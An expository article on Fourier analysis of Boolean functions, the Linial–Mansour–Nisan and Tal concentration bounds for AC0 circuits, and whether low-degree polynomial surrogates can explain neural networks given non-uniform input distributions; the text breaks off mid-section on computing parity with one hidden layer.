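# Low-degree Fourier approximations of neural networks as explanations, and how they depend on the input distribution

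## Fourier expansions of functions on bits, and the argument that they explain networks

A low-degree Fourier approximation of a neural network is a polynomial in the network's input bits that is close to the network's output on average and has only a few inputs in each term. A *low-degree surrogate* is such a polynomial fitted to a network and offered as an account of what the network computes. Surrogates are appealing because a person can read a polynomial with a few dozen short terms but not several million weights. The mathematics comes from the analysis of Boolean functions, a branch of theoretical computer science. Its standard results assume the *uniform distribution*, in which every string of n bits is equally likely, so the bits are independent and unbiased. The *data distribution*, meaning the inputs a network receives in training or use, is usually very different. Neighbouring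 pixels tend to have similar values, and one word makes the next more or less likely. How useful a surrogate is therefore depends on how much of the theory still holds for the data distribution.

### The expansion and its coefficients

Let $f$ assign a real number to every string $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ in which each bit is $+1$ or $-1$. For a set $S$ of positions, write $\chi_S(x) = \prod_{i \in S} x_i$ for the product of the bits in those positions, with the empty product equal to 1. The *Fourier expansion* of $f$ is

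$$f(x) = \sum_{S} \hat f(S)\, \chi_S(x),$$

where the sum runs over all $2^n$ sets of positions and the weights $\hat f(S)$ are the *Fourier coefficients*. The *degree* of a product is the number of inputs in it, and the degree of a polynomial is the largest degree among its terms.

Every function on bits has exactly one such expansion. O'Donnell (2021) proves existence by interpolation in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*. For a fixed string $a$, the product of the factors $(1 + a_i x_i)/2$ equals 1 when $x = a$ and 0 at every other string. Multiplying each of these indicators by $f(a)$ and summing over all $a$ gives $f$. No squares remain after expanding the sum, because $x_i^2 = 1$. The expansion is unique because the $2^n$ products of variables span the $2^n$-dimensional vector space of functions on $n$ bits, so they form a basis.

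So far there is no probability in any of this. The expansion is a rewriting of the table of values of $f$, and it is the same whatever inputs $f$ will meet. The uniform distribution comes in with the formula for a coefficient:

$$\hat f(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x)\, \chi_S(x)], \qquad x \text{ uniform}.$$

The formula holds because the products are *orthogonal* under uniform inputs, meaning that the average of $\chi_S(x)\chi_T(x)$ is 0 whenever $S$ and $T$ differ. Any bit that appears in both products is squared, which gives 1, so $\chi_S(x)\chi_T(x)$ equals the product of the bits that appear in exactly one of them. Because the bits are independent, the average of this product is the product of their averages, and each average is 0 because the bits are unbiased. If $S = T$, no bits remain and the average is 1. Averaging $f(x)\chi_S(x)$ therefore removes every term of the expansion except $\hat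 f(S)$. The proof requires the bits to be independent and unbiased, and real data seldom have either property.

When $f$ outputs only $\pm 1$, a coefficient is the fraction of inputs on which $f$ agrees with the product, minus the fraction on which it disagrees.

Squaring the expansion and averaging gives *Parseval's identity*. All the cross terms vanish by orthogonality, and

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x)^2] = \sum_S \hat f(S)^2.$$

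When the outputs are $\pm 1$, the left side is 1, so the squared coefficients add up to 1. The *weight* of a product is its squared coefficient, and $W^k[f]$ is the total weight of the products of degree exactly $k$. A function has *Fourier concentration* up to degree $k$ if its total weight above degree $k$ is at most some small $\varepsilon$.

### Dropping the terms above a given degree

Suppose one wants the polynomial $p$ of degree at most $k$ that comes closest to $f$ in mean squared error under uniform inputs. Parseval's identity, applied to $f - p$, splits the error in two:

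$$\mathbb{E}[(f(x)-p(x))^2] = \sum_{|S| \le k} \bigl(\hat f(S) - \hat p(S)\bigr)^2 + \sum_{|S| > k} \hat f(S)^2.$$

The second sum does not depend on $p$, and the first is zero exactly when $p$ and $f$ have the same coefficients up to degree $k$. The best approximation is therefore $f$ with its higher-degree terms deleted, and the error is the deleted weight. Bun (2022), in *Spectral Concentration and Learning*, describes this truncation as the projection of $f$ onto the subspace spanned by products of at most $k$ bits. Under uniform inputs, Fourier concentration and closeness to a low-degree polynomial are thus the same property. Raising $k$ also adds new terms without changing the old coefficients, which makes it easier to read them one at a time.

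A small mean squared error also means few wrong predictions. If $f$ outputs $\pm 1$ and we predict it with the sign of $p$, every wrong prediction has a squared error of at least 1, so the fraction of wrong predictions is at most the mean squared error.

The majority of three bits shows all of this on a small scale. Its expansion is

$$\mathrm{Maj}_3(x) = \tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2 + \tfrac12 x_3 - \tfrac12 x_1 x_2 x_3.$$

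The coefficient of $x_1$ is $6/8 - 2/8 = 1/2$, because the majority agrees with the first bit on six of the eight strings and disagrees on two. Each of the four coefficients has weight 1/4, so 3/4 of the weight lies at degree 1 and 1/4 at degree 3. Deleting the cubic term leaves a linear polynomial with mean squared error 1/4.

| Bits equal to +1 | Number of strings | Majority | Linear truncation | Squared error |
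|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | +1 | +3/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 3 | +1 | +1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 3 | −1 | −1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | −3/2 | 1/4 |

The truncation is off by one half on every string, but its sign is always right, even though the bound allowed wrong signs on up to a quarter of the inputs. Much the same happens with a majority of many bits. O'Donnell (2008) notes in *Some Topics in Analysis of Boolean Functions* that the weight at degree 1 tends to $2/\pi$, about 0.64, as the number of bits grows. A linear truncation therefore has a mean squared error of about 0.36, but it is a positive multiple of the sum of the bits, so its sign always matches the majority.

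Parity is the opposite case. The parity of n bits is the product $x_1 x_2 \cdots x_n$, which is $-1$ when an odd number of bits are $-1$. This product is a single term with coefficient 1, so all its weight is at degree n. The best approximation of any lower degree is the constant 0, with mean squared error 1, and knowing all but one of the bits gives no information about the parity.

A function of high degree can still have a good low-degree approximation, though. Bun gives the example of the AND of n bits (with $+1$ for true), which also has degree n. AND is true on only one of the $2^n$ strings, so the constant $-1$ approximates it with mean squared error $4/2^n$, which is about four in a million for twenty bits. A function of low degree can also depend on many inputs. For example, $x_1 + \dots + x_n$ has degree 1 and depends on all n.

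Some papers, including *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (2024), call the degree of a product its "frequency". This usage is unrelated to the spatial frequency of an image, which measures how fast brightness varies from pixel to pixel, or to the frequencies of the sine and cosine waves that researchers have found inside networks trained on modular addition.

### Influence and noise sensitivity

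Two quantities connect the coefficients to things one can measure by running the function. The *influence* of input $i$ is the probability, over a uniform $x$, that flipping bit $i$ changes the output. For a function with outputs $\pm 1$,

$$\mathrm{Inf}_i[f] = \sum_{S \ni i} \hat f(S)^2,$$

the total weight of the products that contain $x_i$. In the majority of three, $x_1$ occurs in one linear term and in the cubic term, so its influence is $1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2$. That is right, since a vote matters exactly when the other two split. In parity every input has influence 1.

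Adding the influences of all the inputs counts the weight of each product once for every input in it. The *total influence* is therefore $I = \sum_S |S|\,\hat f(S)^2$, the average degree of the weight. It is 3/2 for the majority of three and n for parity. If the total influence is small, the weight is concentrated on low degrees, because by Markov's inequality at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of it can lie above degree $I/\varepsilon$.

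*Noise sensitivity* is the probability that the output changes when each input bit is independently re-drawn with a small probability $r$. Take a uniform string $x$ and let $y$ be its noisy copy. For a product of $k$ inputs, the average of $\chi_S(x)\chi_S(y)$ is $(1-r)^k$, since a single re-drawn bit is enough to make the two values unrelated. Summing over the expansion gives, for outputs $\pm 1$,

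$$\mathrm{NS}_r[f] = \tfrac12 \sum_{k} \bigl(1 - (1-r)^k\bigr)\, W^k[f].$$

Textbooks usually flip each bit with probability $\delta$ instead of re-drawing it with probability $r$. A re-drawn bit keeps its old value half the time, so $r = 2\delta$. With $r = 0.1$, the majority of three bits changes its output about 7% of the time. Parity on a hundred bits changes almost exactly half the time, as often as it would if the noisy copy were a fresh random string.

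The formula also implies that a function that resists noise cannot have much high-degree weight, because such weight makes a function sensitive to noise. O'Donnell and Bun both prove that the weight above degree $2/r$ is at most three times the noise sensitivity. This bound is useful for networks because we can estimate noise sensitivity by running the network on pairs of inputs, without computing all $2^n$ coefficients.

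### The circuit classes AC0 and TC0

A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of logic gates. Its *size* is the number of gates, its *depth* is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, and the *fan-in* of a gate is the number of wires that enter it. *AC0* is a class of function families, each with one function for every number of inputs n. A family is in AC0 if circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates of any fan-in can compute it with a depth that stays fixed as n grows and a size bounded by a polynomial in n.

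The AND of n bits is trivially in AC0, but parity is not, because a constant-depth circuit for parity needs more than polynomially many gates. The MIT lecture notes *Fourier-based learning algorithms* credit this result to Furst, Saxe and Sipser and to Håstad.

*TC0* is the class obtained by adding threshold gates, which output true when enough of their inputs are true (majority is the standard example). These gates make parity easy to compute. One layer tests whether at least 1, at least 2, and so on up to at least n of the bits are $-1$, and each test outputs 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Adding the results with alternating signs, starting with a plus, gives 1 if the number of $-1$s is odd and 0 if it is even, so a final threshold gate can compute parity by testing whether the total is at least 1. Two layers and n + 1 gates suffice, if the last gate may use negative weights. A single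 threshold gate computes a weighted majority. According to O'Donnell's tutorial, every weighted majority, like majority itself, has all but $\varepsilon$ of its Fourier weight below a degree of order $1/\varepsilon^2$, so putting the weight at the highest degrees requires composing threshold gates.

Complexity theorists also know much less about what TC0 circuits cannot do. *Depth-d Threshold Circuits vs. Depth-(d+1) AND-OR Trees* (Hatami, Hoza and colleagues, 2022) gives a function that AND and OR gates can compute in depth d + 1 with linearly many wires, but that threshold circuits of depth d cannot compute even with slightly more than linearly many wires. That wire count matched the best lower bounds then known for explicit functions.

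### From circuits to explanations

The argument that a low-degree polynomial can explain a network has four steps.

1. A neural network, with its inputs written as bits, is a circuit of bounded depth.
2. Circuits of bounded depth have Fourier concentration under the uniform distribution.
3. A function with Fourier concentration is close to a low-degree polynomial.
4. A low-degree polynomial that is close to the network explains the network.

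Concentration gives a close polynomial by the projection identity above. Bounded-depth circuits in AC0 have concentration, a theorem that *Low-Degree Learning from Localization Schemes* (2026) traces to Linial, Mansour and Nisan. The same claim is false for TC0, with parity as a counterexample, so the argument depends on which kind of circuit a network is. An artificial neuron adds up weighted inputs and responds to the total, which looks more like a threshold gate than an AND gate.

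The "low" degree in the theorem grows as a power of the logarithm of the circuit's size. O'Donnell's tutorial gives an example for which no constant degree is enough. The "Tribes" function, an OR of ANDs over separate groups of about $\log n$ bits each, is in AC0 with depth two, but its weight at any fixed degree vanishes as n grows. On 100 bits, a polynomial of degree 2 has up to 5,051 terms. At degree 7, roughly the logarithm of 100 to base 2, it has up to 17 billion, which is far fewer than $2^{100}$ but still too many for anyone to read. An explanation in the ordinary sense needs the weight to be on products that are few as well as short, and Fourier concentration guarantees only that they are short.

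The claim that a close approximation explains a network can't be treated mathematically until "explains" is defined. Linial, Mansour and Nisan wanted to learn an unknown function from random examples, by producing a hypothesis that agrees with it on most uniformly drawn inputs. Their low-degree algorithm estimates each low-degree coefficient by an average over the examples and outputs the sign of the resulting polynomial. *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations* (2022) uses this estimation procedure to explain models, with almost the same formulas, but the user may want something very different from the polynomial. Wareham and co-authors (2024), who study how hard it is to find circuits inside networks, distinguish between how such a circuit helps with description, explanation and prediction. For polynomials, three senses of "explains" seem worth separating.

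Predicting outputs requires only a close approximation, provided that the inputs come from the distribution on which closeness was measured. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that concentration is always relative to a distribution. For example, the constant "false" predicts the AND of twenty bits almost perfectly on uniform inputs, but it would be useless in a setting where all twenty bits are often true together.

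An explanation can also name the interactions that matter, meaning the groups of inputs whose joint value affects the output. Under uniform inputs, the terms a truncation keeps have their true coefficients, so it can mislead only by leaving terms out, but those terms can be large. For the majority of three bits, the sign of the linear truncation predicts every output correctly. Yet the truncation contains no interactions, although the cubic coefficient in the full expansion is as large in magnitude as any other. Influences computed from the truncation are 1/4 per input, half the true value. Even a truncation with a mean squared error of 0.01 can be missing a term with a coefficient of 0.1.

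In the most demanding sense, explaining a network means describing its internal computation. This is the aim of mechanistic interpretability, which *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) describes as a field that "seeks to decipher the algorithms utilized by neural networks". A Fourier expansion depends only on which outputs go with which inputs, so it cannot distinguish between different ways of computing the same function. For example, one can compute the majority of three bits with an OR of three ANDs, one for each pair of bits, or with a single threshold gate that adds the bits and checks the sign. These circuits have the same Fourier expansion even though they share no gates.

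## Why bounded-depth circuits are close to low-degree polynomials under uniform inputs

The claim that AC0 circuits have Fourier concentration is a theorem with explicit constants. Linial, Mansour and Nisan (1993), in *Constant Depth Circuits, Fourier Transform, and Learnability*, proved that if a circuit of depth $d$ with $M$ gates computes $f$, then for every whole number $t$

$$\sum_{|S| > t} \hat f(S)^2 \;\le\; 2M \cdot 2^{-t^{1/d}/20}.$$

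Complexity theorists already knew that small circuits of constant depth agree with parity on barely more than half of all inputs. Since a coefficient $\hat f(S)$ measures agreement with the parity of the bits in $S$, each high-degree coefficient must be tiny. The theorem is stronger because it bounds the sum of the squares of all these coefficients, and there can be exponentially many of them.

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\varepsilon$ gives the degree that is enough for a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$, namely $(20 \log (2M/\varepsilon))^d$, with logarithms to base 2. Tal (2017), in *Tight Bounds on The Fourier Spectrum of AC0*, proved the sharper bound

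$$\sum_{|S| \ge k} \hat f(S)^2 \;\le\; 2 \cdot 2^{-k/(c_d (\log M)^{d-1})}, \qquad c_d = 60d \cdot 192^{d-1},$$

so that degree $c_d (\log M)^{d-1} \log(2/\varepsilon)$ suffices. This has one power of $\log M$ fewer, and $\varepsilon$ enters only through a single logarithm.

Both papers count size and depth in the same way. Size is the number of AND and OR gates, negated inputs add nothing to size or depth, and an OR of ANDs has depth 2. A circuit with NOT gates further up can be converted to this form by using De Morgan's laws to move the negations down to the inputs. Håstad (2002), in *A slight sharpening of LMN*, notes that this at most doubles the size.

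The theorem describes how the degree grows with the circuit, but its constants are too large to give a usable degree for a particular circuit. Take depth 2, 1,000 gates and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The 1993 formula gives a degree of about 124,000, which is uninformative unless the circuit has more inputs than that. Tal's formula gives about 1.8 million, and at this depth and accuracy it gives a lower degree than the older one only when $M$ exceeds roughly $2^{425}$. For depth 2, a direct argument lowers the degree to about 4,100. It first deletes every AND of more than 21 inputs, which changes the output on fewer than 3 strings in 10,000. It then uses a bound of Mansour's, quoted by Tal, that for an OR of ANDs with at most $w$ inputs each, the weight at or above degree $k$ is at most $4 \cdot 2^{-k/(20w)}$. A degree that works for every circuit of this size must be at least 10, because an OR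 of 512 ANDs can compute the parity of ten bits.

### Random restrictions and the switching lemma

The idea of the proof is to fix most of the inputs at random, show that what remains of the circuit has very low degree, and work back to the original function.

A *random restriction* with parameter $p$ leaves each input free with probability $p$ and otherwise sets it to $+1$ or $-1$ by a fair coin, independently of the others. Setting the free inputs by fair coins as well produces a uniform string. Because the theorem assumes uniform inputs, averaging over them is the same as averaging over restrictions and free bits. If the bits were correlated, fixing some of them would change the distribution of the rest.

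Restrictions simplify AND and OR gates, because one false input makes an AND false and one true input makes an OR true. They don't simplify parity in this way, because any restriction leaves either the parity of the free bits or its negation.

The formula $(x_1 \wedge x_2) \vee (x_3 \wedge x_4) \vee (x_5 \wedge x_6)$ is an OR of small ANDs. Rewriting it as an AND of ORs takes eight ORs, one for each way of picking one input from every pair, and with $m$ pairs it takes $2^m$. If a restriction sets $x_1$ and $x_4$ to true and $x_3$ and $x_6$ to false, the second and third ANDs become false and the formula reduces to $x_2$, which is already an AND of ORs.

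The switching lemma, which Johan Håstad proved in 1986, makes this general. It uses *decision trees*, procedures that look up one input at a time, choose the next input according to the values found so far, and end in an answer. The depth of a tree is the largest number of inputs it ever looks up. Let $g$ be an OR of ANDs, or an AND of ORs, in which each bottom gate has at most $w$ inputs. After a random restriction with parameter $p$,

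$$\Pr[\,g \text{ has no decision tree of depth } s\,] \;\le\; (5pw)^s.$$

The bound does not depend on the number of bottom gates, so with $p = 1/(10w)$ the probability is at most $2^{-s}$ even if $g$ is an OR of a billion ANDs.

A decision tree of depth $s$ can be written as an OR of ANDs, with one AND of at most $s$ inputs for each path that ends in "true". It can also be written as an AND of ORs, with one OR for each path that ends in "false", which is true whenever the input does not follow that path. The lemma therefore lets one switch between the two forms without the exponential blow-up.

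Tal proves a many-formula version using an approach of Razborov's, and the idea is short for a single formula. A decision tree goes through the ANDs in a fixed order, skips those that the restriction has already made false, and looks up all the free inputs of the next one. If that AND turns out true, the tree answers "true", and otherwise it continues. Suppose a restriction is bad, meaning that the tree can look up $s$ inputs or more. Fixing $s$ of those inputs to the values that would have made their ANDs true multiplies the restriction's probability by $((1-p)/(2p))^s$, because a free input has probability $p$ and an input fixed to a given value has probability $(1-p)/2$. The original restriction can be recovered from the extended one with a little side information. We can use the ANDs that are now true to identify the ANDs the tree looked up, so for each input it is enough to record its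 position among at most $w$ places and a few more bits. Grouping the bad restrictions by their side information gives at most $(\text{constant} \cdot w)^s$ classes, each with probability at most $(2p/(1-p))^s$. The probability that a restriction is bad therefore has a bound of the form $(\text{constant} \cdot pw)^s$.

This count also depends on uniformity. The factor is the same for every choice of values only because the fixed bits are independent fair coin flips.

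### Removing the layers one at a time

Linial and colleagues arrange the circuit in alternating levels of AND and OR gates, pick a target $s$ for the final degree, and then apply $d$ restrictions in a row.

A random restriction with $p = 1/10$ reduces the width of the bottom gates. Suppose these gates are ANDs. The restriction sets each input to false with probability 0.45, so an AND with $2s$ or more inputs has no false input with probability at most $0.55^{2s}$, which is less than $2^{-s}$. An AND with fewer inputs keeps $s$ or more of them free with probability below $2^{-s}$. Except with small probability, every bottom gate then has at most $s$ inputs. The calculation again needs independent, balanced bits, because an AND whose inputs are nearly always true together would usually not be set to false.

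We then apply $d-2$ restrictions with $p = 1/(10s)$. Before each restriction, the lowest two levels consist of formulas such as ORs of ANDs, where each AND has at most $s$ inputs. By the switching lemma, each formula becomes a decision tree of depth $s$ with probability at least $1 - 2^{-s}$, and we can rewrite this tree as an AND of ORs with at most $s$ inputs each. The gates on the level above are also ANDs, so the two levels of ANDs merge and the circuit's depth falls by one. The rewriting can create many new ORs at the bottom, but the bound in the switching lemma doesn't depend on their number.

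A circuit of depth 2 is left. One more restriction with $p = 1/(10s)$ turns it into a single decision tree of depth $s$.

Bun shows that the function computed by such a tree has degree at most $s$. Whether an input reaches a given leaf depends on at most $s$ bits, so the indicator for that leaf is a polynomial of degree at most $s$. The function is the sum of these indicators, each multiplied by the answer at its leaf. Neither this step nor the merging of layers depends on the input distribution.

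Each gate of the original circuit contributes a failure probability of at most $2^{-s}$ exactly once. Writing $f_\rho$ for what remains of $f$ after all the restrictions, we get

$$\Pr[\deg f_\rho > s] \;\le\; M \cdot 2^{-s}, \qquad \text{when } p = \frac{1}{10^d s^{d-1}}$$

is the probability that an input is still free at the end. For a circuit of depth 3 and $s = 10$, that leaves one input in 100,000.

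### Returning to the original function

It remains to show that $f$ itself has little high-degree weight if $f_\rho$ usually has low degree. When a restriction fixes some of the bits in a product, those bits become a sign, and what is left is the product of the free bits. Several products of $f$ can shrink to the same product $B$ of free bits, so their coefficients add up:

$$\hat f_\rho(B) = \sum_{C} \hat f(B \cup C)\, \chi_C(R),$$

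where $C$ runs over the sets of fixed inputs and $R$ is the string of their values. Squaring this and averaging over $R$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_R\bigl[\hat f_\rho(B)^2\bigr] = \sum_{C} \hat f(B \cup C)^2.$$

The cross terms vanish because the products $\chi_C$ are orthogonal under uniform values. Without orthogonality, large coefficients of $f$ could cancel when the restriction adds them together, and a low degree after restriction would give no information about the weight before it.

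On average, then, restriction moves weight down without destroying any. The weight on a product of $j$ inputs ends up at a degree equal to the number of those inputs that stay free, which is $pj$ on average. If $j > t$ and $pt \ge 8$, at least half of the time more than $pt/2$ of them stay free. Therefore, with $W^{>t}[f]$ for the weight of $f$ above degree $t$,

$$W^{>t}[f] \;\le\; 2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[W^{>pt/2}[f_\rho]\bigr] \;\le\; 2 \Pr[\deg f_\rho > pt/2].$$

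The last inequality holds because $f_\rho$ has total Fourier weight 1, by Parseval's identity. Its weight above degree $pt/2$ is therefore at most 1 if its degree exceeds $pt/2$, and 0 otherwise.

Setting $s = pt/2$ connects this to the previous bound. Since $p$ is about $1/(10^d s^{d-1})$, the degree $t = 2s/p$ is about $2 \cdot 10^d s^d$. So $s$ is proportional to $t^{1/d}$, and Linial and colleagues take $s = t^{1/d}/20$. This gives the theorem, which bounds the weight above $t$ by $2M \cdot 2^{-s}$. The exponent is $1/d$ because $t$ grows as $s^d$, since each of the $d-1$ restrictions contributes a factor of $s$ and the degree of the final tree contributes one more.

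### Why the sharper bound holds, and how sharp it is

In the 1993 proof, each conversion may fail with probability at most about $\varepsilon/M$, so $s$ has to be about $\log(M/\varepsilon)$. Each layer multiplies the degree by this amount, so all $d$ factors depend on $\varepsilon$.

Tal avoids this with a lemma that Håstad published in 2014. The restriction leaves each input free with probability of order $1/\log M$, regardless of $\varepsilon$, so some conversions fail too often. A single decision tree, shared by all the gates in the layer, repairs these failures by querying $D$ more inputs. Every gate then has its own tree of depth about $\log M$, except with probability at most $M \cdot 2^{-D}$.

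Looking up one input adds at most 1 to the degree, because the weight of a function at or above degree $k$ is at most the average of the weights at or above $k-1$ of the two functions obtained by setting that input to $+1$ and to $-1$. Looking up $D$ inputs therefore adds at most $D$ to the degree, whereas a stronger restriction would multiply it. Only $D$ has to grow with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, and that logarithm appears once in the final bound.

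The degree can be improved only by constant factors. Håstad describes circuits, which he calls folklore, that compute the parity of $s^{d-1}$ bits in depth $d$ with about $2^s$ gates. Each circuit is a tree of small parities on $s$ bits each, written alternately as ANDs of ORs and ORs of ANDs, with adjacent levels merged. All the Fourier weight of this function is at degree $s^{d-1}$, which is about $(\log M)^{d-1}$. The factor $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ is also necessary, as shown by the function that splits $n$ bits into groups of $s^{d-1}$, computes the parity of each group, and takes the OR of the results. When the OR is false, every group has even parity, so the whole string does too. The product of all $n$ bits therefore has a coefficient of at least $2^{-n/s^{d-1}}$, and an approximation with error below the square of that number needs degree $n$.

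Tal also shows that all but $\varepsilon$ of the weight lies on at most $2^{O(\log\log M \cdot (\log M)^{d-1} \cdot \log(1/\varepsilon))}$ products, which can be far fewer than all the short products. This bound does not depend on the number of inputs, and for depth 2 it is only slightly more than a polynomial in $M$.

Some functions still need many terms. One example splits ten bits into pairs, takes the AND of each pair, and computes the parity of the five results. Its 1,024 coefficients all equal $+1/32$ or $-1/32$, so capturing 99% of the weight takes 1,014 of them. Tal points out that depth-$d$ circuits of size polynomial in $M$ can compute the same function on $(\log M)^{d-1}$ bits, and approximating it there takes on the order of $2^{(\log M)^{d-1}}$ terms. For depth 3 or more, this grows faster than any power of $M$, so a circuit can be much smaller than any polynomial that approximates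 it, even under uniform inputs.

### Parity, sensitivity and majority

The theorem gives another proof that parity is not in AC0. All the weight of parity is at degree $n$, so Tal's bound requires $2 \cdot 2^{-n/(c_d (\log M)^{d-1})} \ge 1$, and hence

$$M \;\ge\; 2^{(n/c_d)^{1/(d-1)}}.$$

At any fixed depth, this bound grows faster than any polynomial in $n$. It has the right form, since the folklore circuits have the same exponent $1/(d-1)$. This derivation is roundabout, because the switching lemma gives the result directly. Restrictions that leave many inputs free make a small circuit constant, but never parity.

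AC0 functions also have low total influence, which equals the sum over $k \ge 1$ of the Fourier weight at or above degree $k$. Linial and colleagues, who call this quantity average sensitivity, proved a bound of order $(\log n)^d$ for circuits of polynomial size. Under Tal's bound, the terms of the sum shrink geometrically, so the total is at most of order $(\log M)^{d-1}$. Parity on $(\log M)^{d-1}$ bits attains this order. Flipping one randomly chosen bit of a random string therefore changes the output with probability at most of order $(\log M)^{d-1}/n$. Noise sensitivity is also small, because the formula in terms of weights bounds it by $r/2$ times the total influence when each bit is re-drawn with probability $r$.

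Linial and colleagues use this to show that AC0 circuits cannot generate pseudorandom functions, which no efficient test can distinguish from truly random ones. Their test picks a random input string, flips one random bit and compares the function's outputs on the two strings. The outputs differ half the time for a truly random function but almost never for an AC0 function.

Majority is more instructive than parity because it has a low-degree approximation but is still not in AC0, since its total influence grows like $0.8\sqrt{n}$, faster than any power of $\log n$. Tal proves the stronger result that a circuit of depth $d$ and size $M$ agrees with majority on at most $1/2 + O((\log M)^{d-1}/\sqrt{n})$ of the inputs, as long as $(\log M)^{d-1}$ is not too large compared with $n$. They disagree because of how their Fourier weight is spread, since both the circuit and majority have nearly all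 of it at low degrees. For an AC0 function, the absolute values of the degree-$k$ coefficients add up to at most $O((\log M)^{d-1})^k$, so at each low degree any substantial weight has to sit on comparatively few products. Majority spreads its degree-1 weight evenly over all $n$ inputs. A good low-degree approximation of a network is therefore no evidence that the network resembles an AC0 circuit, since even a single threshold gate is a counterexample.

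### Learning a circuit from uniform examples

The low-degree algorithm of Linial, Mansour and Nisan requires only that some circuit of depth $d$ with $M$ gates computes the unknown function $f$. The following steps learn $f$ with an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$ and fail with probability at most $\delta$.

1. Choose a degree $k$ above which the theorem guarantees a weight of at most $\varepsilon/2$.
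2. Collect $(8n^k/\varepsilon)\ln(2n^k/\delta)$ uniformly random strings $x$ with their values $f(x)$.
3. For every set $S$ of at most $k$ inputs, compute the average of $f(x)\chi_S(x)$ over the examples and call it $a_S$.
4. Predict the sign of $\sum_{|S| \le k} a_S\, \chi_S(x)$ on each new string $x$.

Step 3 estimates about $n^k$ coefficients. With this many examples, a standard concentration inequality shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, all the estimates have squared error at most $\varepsilon/(2n^k)$. These squared errors sum to at most $\varepsilon/2$, and the deleted high-degree terms add at most $\varepsilon/2$. By Parseval's identity, the polynomial has mean squared error at most $\varepsilon$, so its sign is wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the strings.

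The running time is roughly $n^k$. For circuits of polynomial size and a fixed error, the 1993 bound makes this $n^{O((\log n)^d)}$. With Tal's bound, Bun gives it as $n^{O((\log M)^{d-1}\log(1/\varepsilon))}$. Such a time is *quasipolynomial*, meaning that the exponent grows only as a power of a logarithm. For 1,000 inputs, $n^{\log n}$ is about $10^{30}$, which is too large to be practical but far smaller than the $10^{301}$ rows of the full table of values. Someone who can also choose the strings on which to evaluate $f$, as the owner of a network can, may do better. For ORs of polynomially many ANDs, Mansour found an algorithm that uses such choices and takes time $n^{O(\log\log n)}$.

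Linial, Mansour and Nisan state that their method works only for uniformly distributed examples. Both the estimates in step 3 and the bound on the deleted terms fail without that assumption. Servedio (2025) reports in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* that no known learner works for every distribution in time $2^{o(n)}$, even for circuits of depth 3. He also cites a result of Sherstov and Wu on polynomials whose sign must match the circuit's output on every string. For some polynomial-size circuits of depth $d$, such a polynomial needs a degree of about $n^{(d-1)/(d+1)}$, up to logarithmic factors. At depth 3 that is about $\sqrt{n}$, whereas a power of $\log n$ is enough for closeness on average. Extensions to particular correlated distributions came only in 2026, including *Learning AC0 under Locally Sampleable Graphical Models* (Feng,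 Yang and colleagues, 2026).

Razborov and Smolensky showed in 1987 that low-degree polynomials over a finite field, where one adds and multiplies modulo a prime, also approximate AC0 circuits. Linial and colleagues remark that these approximations exist for any probability distribution on the inputs, not only the uniform one. However, their coefficients are residues modulo a prime, which have no size, so one cannot rank the terms by importance or drop the small ones, as one can with a Fourier expansion.

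## Whether the circuit theorem applies to neural networks

Linial, Mansour and Nisan proved their theorem for circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates. Applying it to a network requires showing that such a circuit, with small depth and a manageable number of gates, computes the same function. Bounded-depth networks can compute everything in AC0, because a neuron that fires only when all its inputs are true is an AND gate, and one that fires when at least one input is true is an OR gate. They can also compute functions that have no low-degree approximation.

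### How the theorem entered writing on deep learning

Tomaso Poggio and his co-authors brought AC0 into a discussion of why deep networks outperform shallow ones. In *Learning Functions*, Mhaskar, Liao and Poggio (2016) compared networks with one hidden layer to deep networks arranged as a binary tree, where each node combines two values from the level below. The nodes contain smoothed ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and 0 otherwise. For a target function with the same tree structure, $n$ inputs and $r$ bounded derivatives, a deep network with about $\varepsilon^{-2/r}$ parameters is guaranteed to achieve an error of $\varepsilon$, while the same guarantee for a shallow network requires about $\varepsilon^{-n/r}$.

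Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2017) bring up the circuit theorem in a later review, *Why and When Can Deep – but Not Shallow – Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality*, noting that AC0 functions have most of their Fourier weight on low-degree terms. They also mention the low-degree algorithm and a second algorithm that looks for large coefficients of any degree.

This remark is about Boolean functions. Poggio and colleagues draw a loose parallel between the tree structure of a deep network and the structure of a particular sparse polynomial. They also point out that the few coefficients that approximate a function well often belong to high-degree terms. They do not claim in this remark that neural networks are in AC0 or that trained networks have a low-degree spectrum.

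Their own theorems concern binary trees, whose depth grows with the number of inputs. A binary tree over $n$ inputs has $\log_2 n$ levels, whereas AC0 requires a fixed depth. Their standard example of a function that benefits from depth is the product $x_1 x_2 \cdots x_n$, which is parity on $\pm 1$ inputs. They also measure error by its largest value over all inputs, because they want their results on compositional functions to hold regardless of the unknown data distribution. The AC0 theorem bounds an average over uniform bits, so it does depend on the distribution.

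The review also suggests writing a network's real-valued inputs as bits by dividing each input's range into $k$ parts and using one indicator bit for each part. Exactly one bit in each group of $k$ is then 1. Uniformly random bits almost never satisfy this condition. For 784 pixels with eight brightness levels each, the probability is $(8/256)^{784} = 2^{-3920}$, so an average over uniform bits is almost entirely over strings that encode no image. Writing each brightness as a three-bit number avoids this problem.

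The mismatch is more serious for parity. Poggio and colleagues state that deep networks can represent parity with exponentially fewer units than shallow ones, and they connect this to Håstad's lower bound for shallow circuits. They add that others, including Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, have often cited Håstad's results in support of depth. But Håstad's bound applies to circuits of AND and OR gates, and the exponential gap does not exist for threshold or ReLU units on $\pm 1$ inputs.

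### Parity with one hidden layer

The TC0 circuit for parity is already a network with one hidden layer. Let $k$ be the number of bits equal to $-1$, and let $h_j$ be the output of the threshold unit that tests whether $k \ge j$. Then

$$x_1 x_2 \cdots x_n = 1 - 2\,(h_1 - h_2 + h_3 - \cdots \pm h_n).$$

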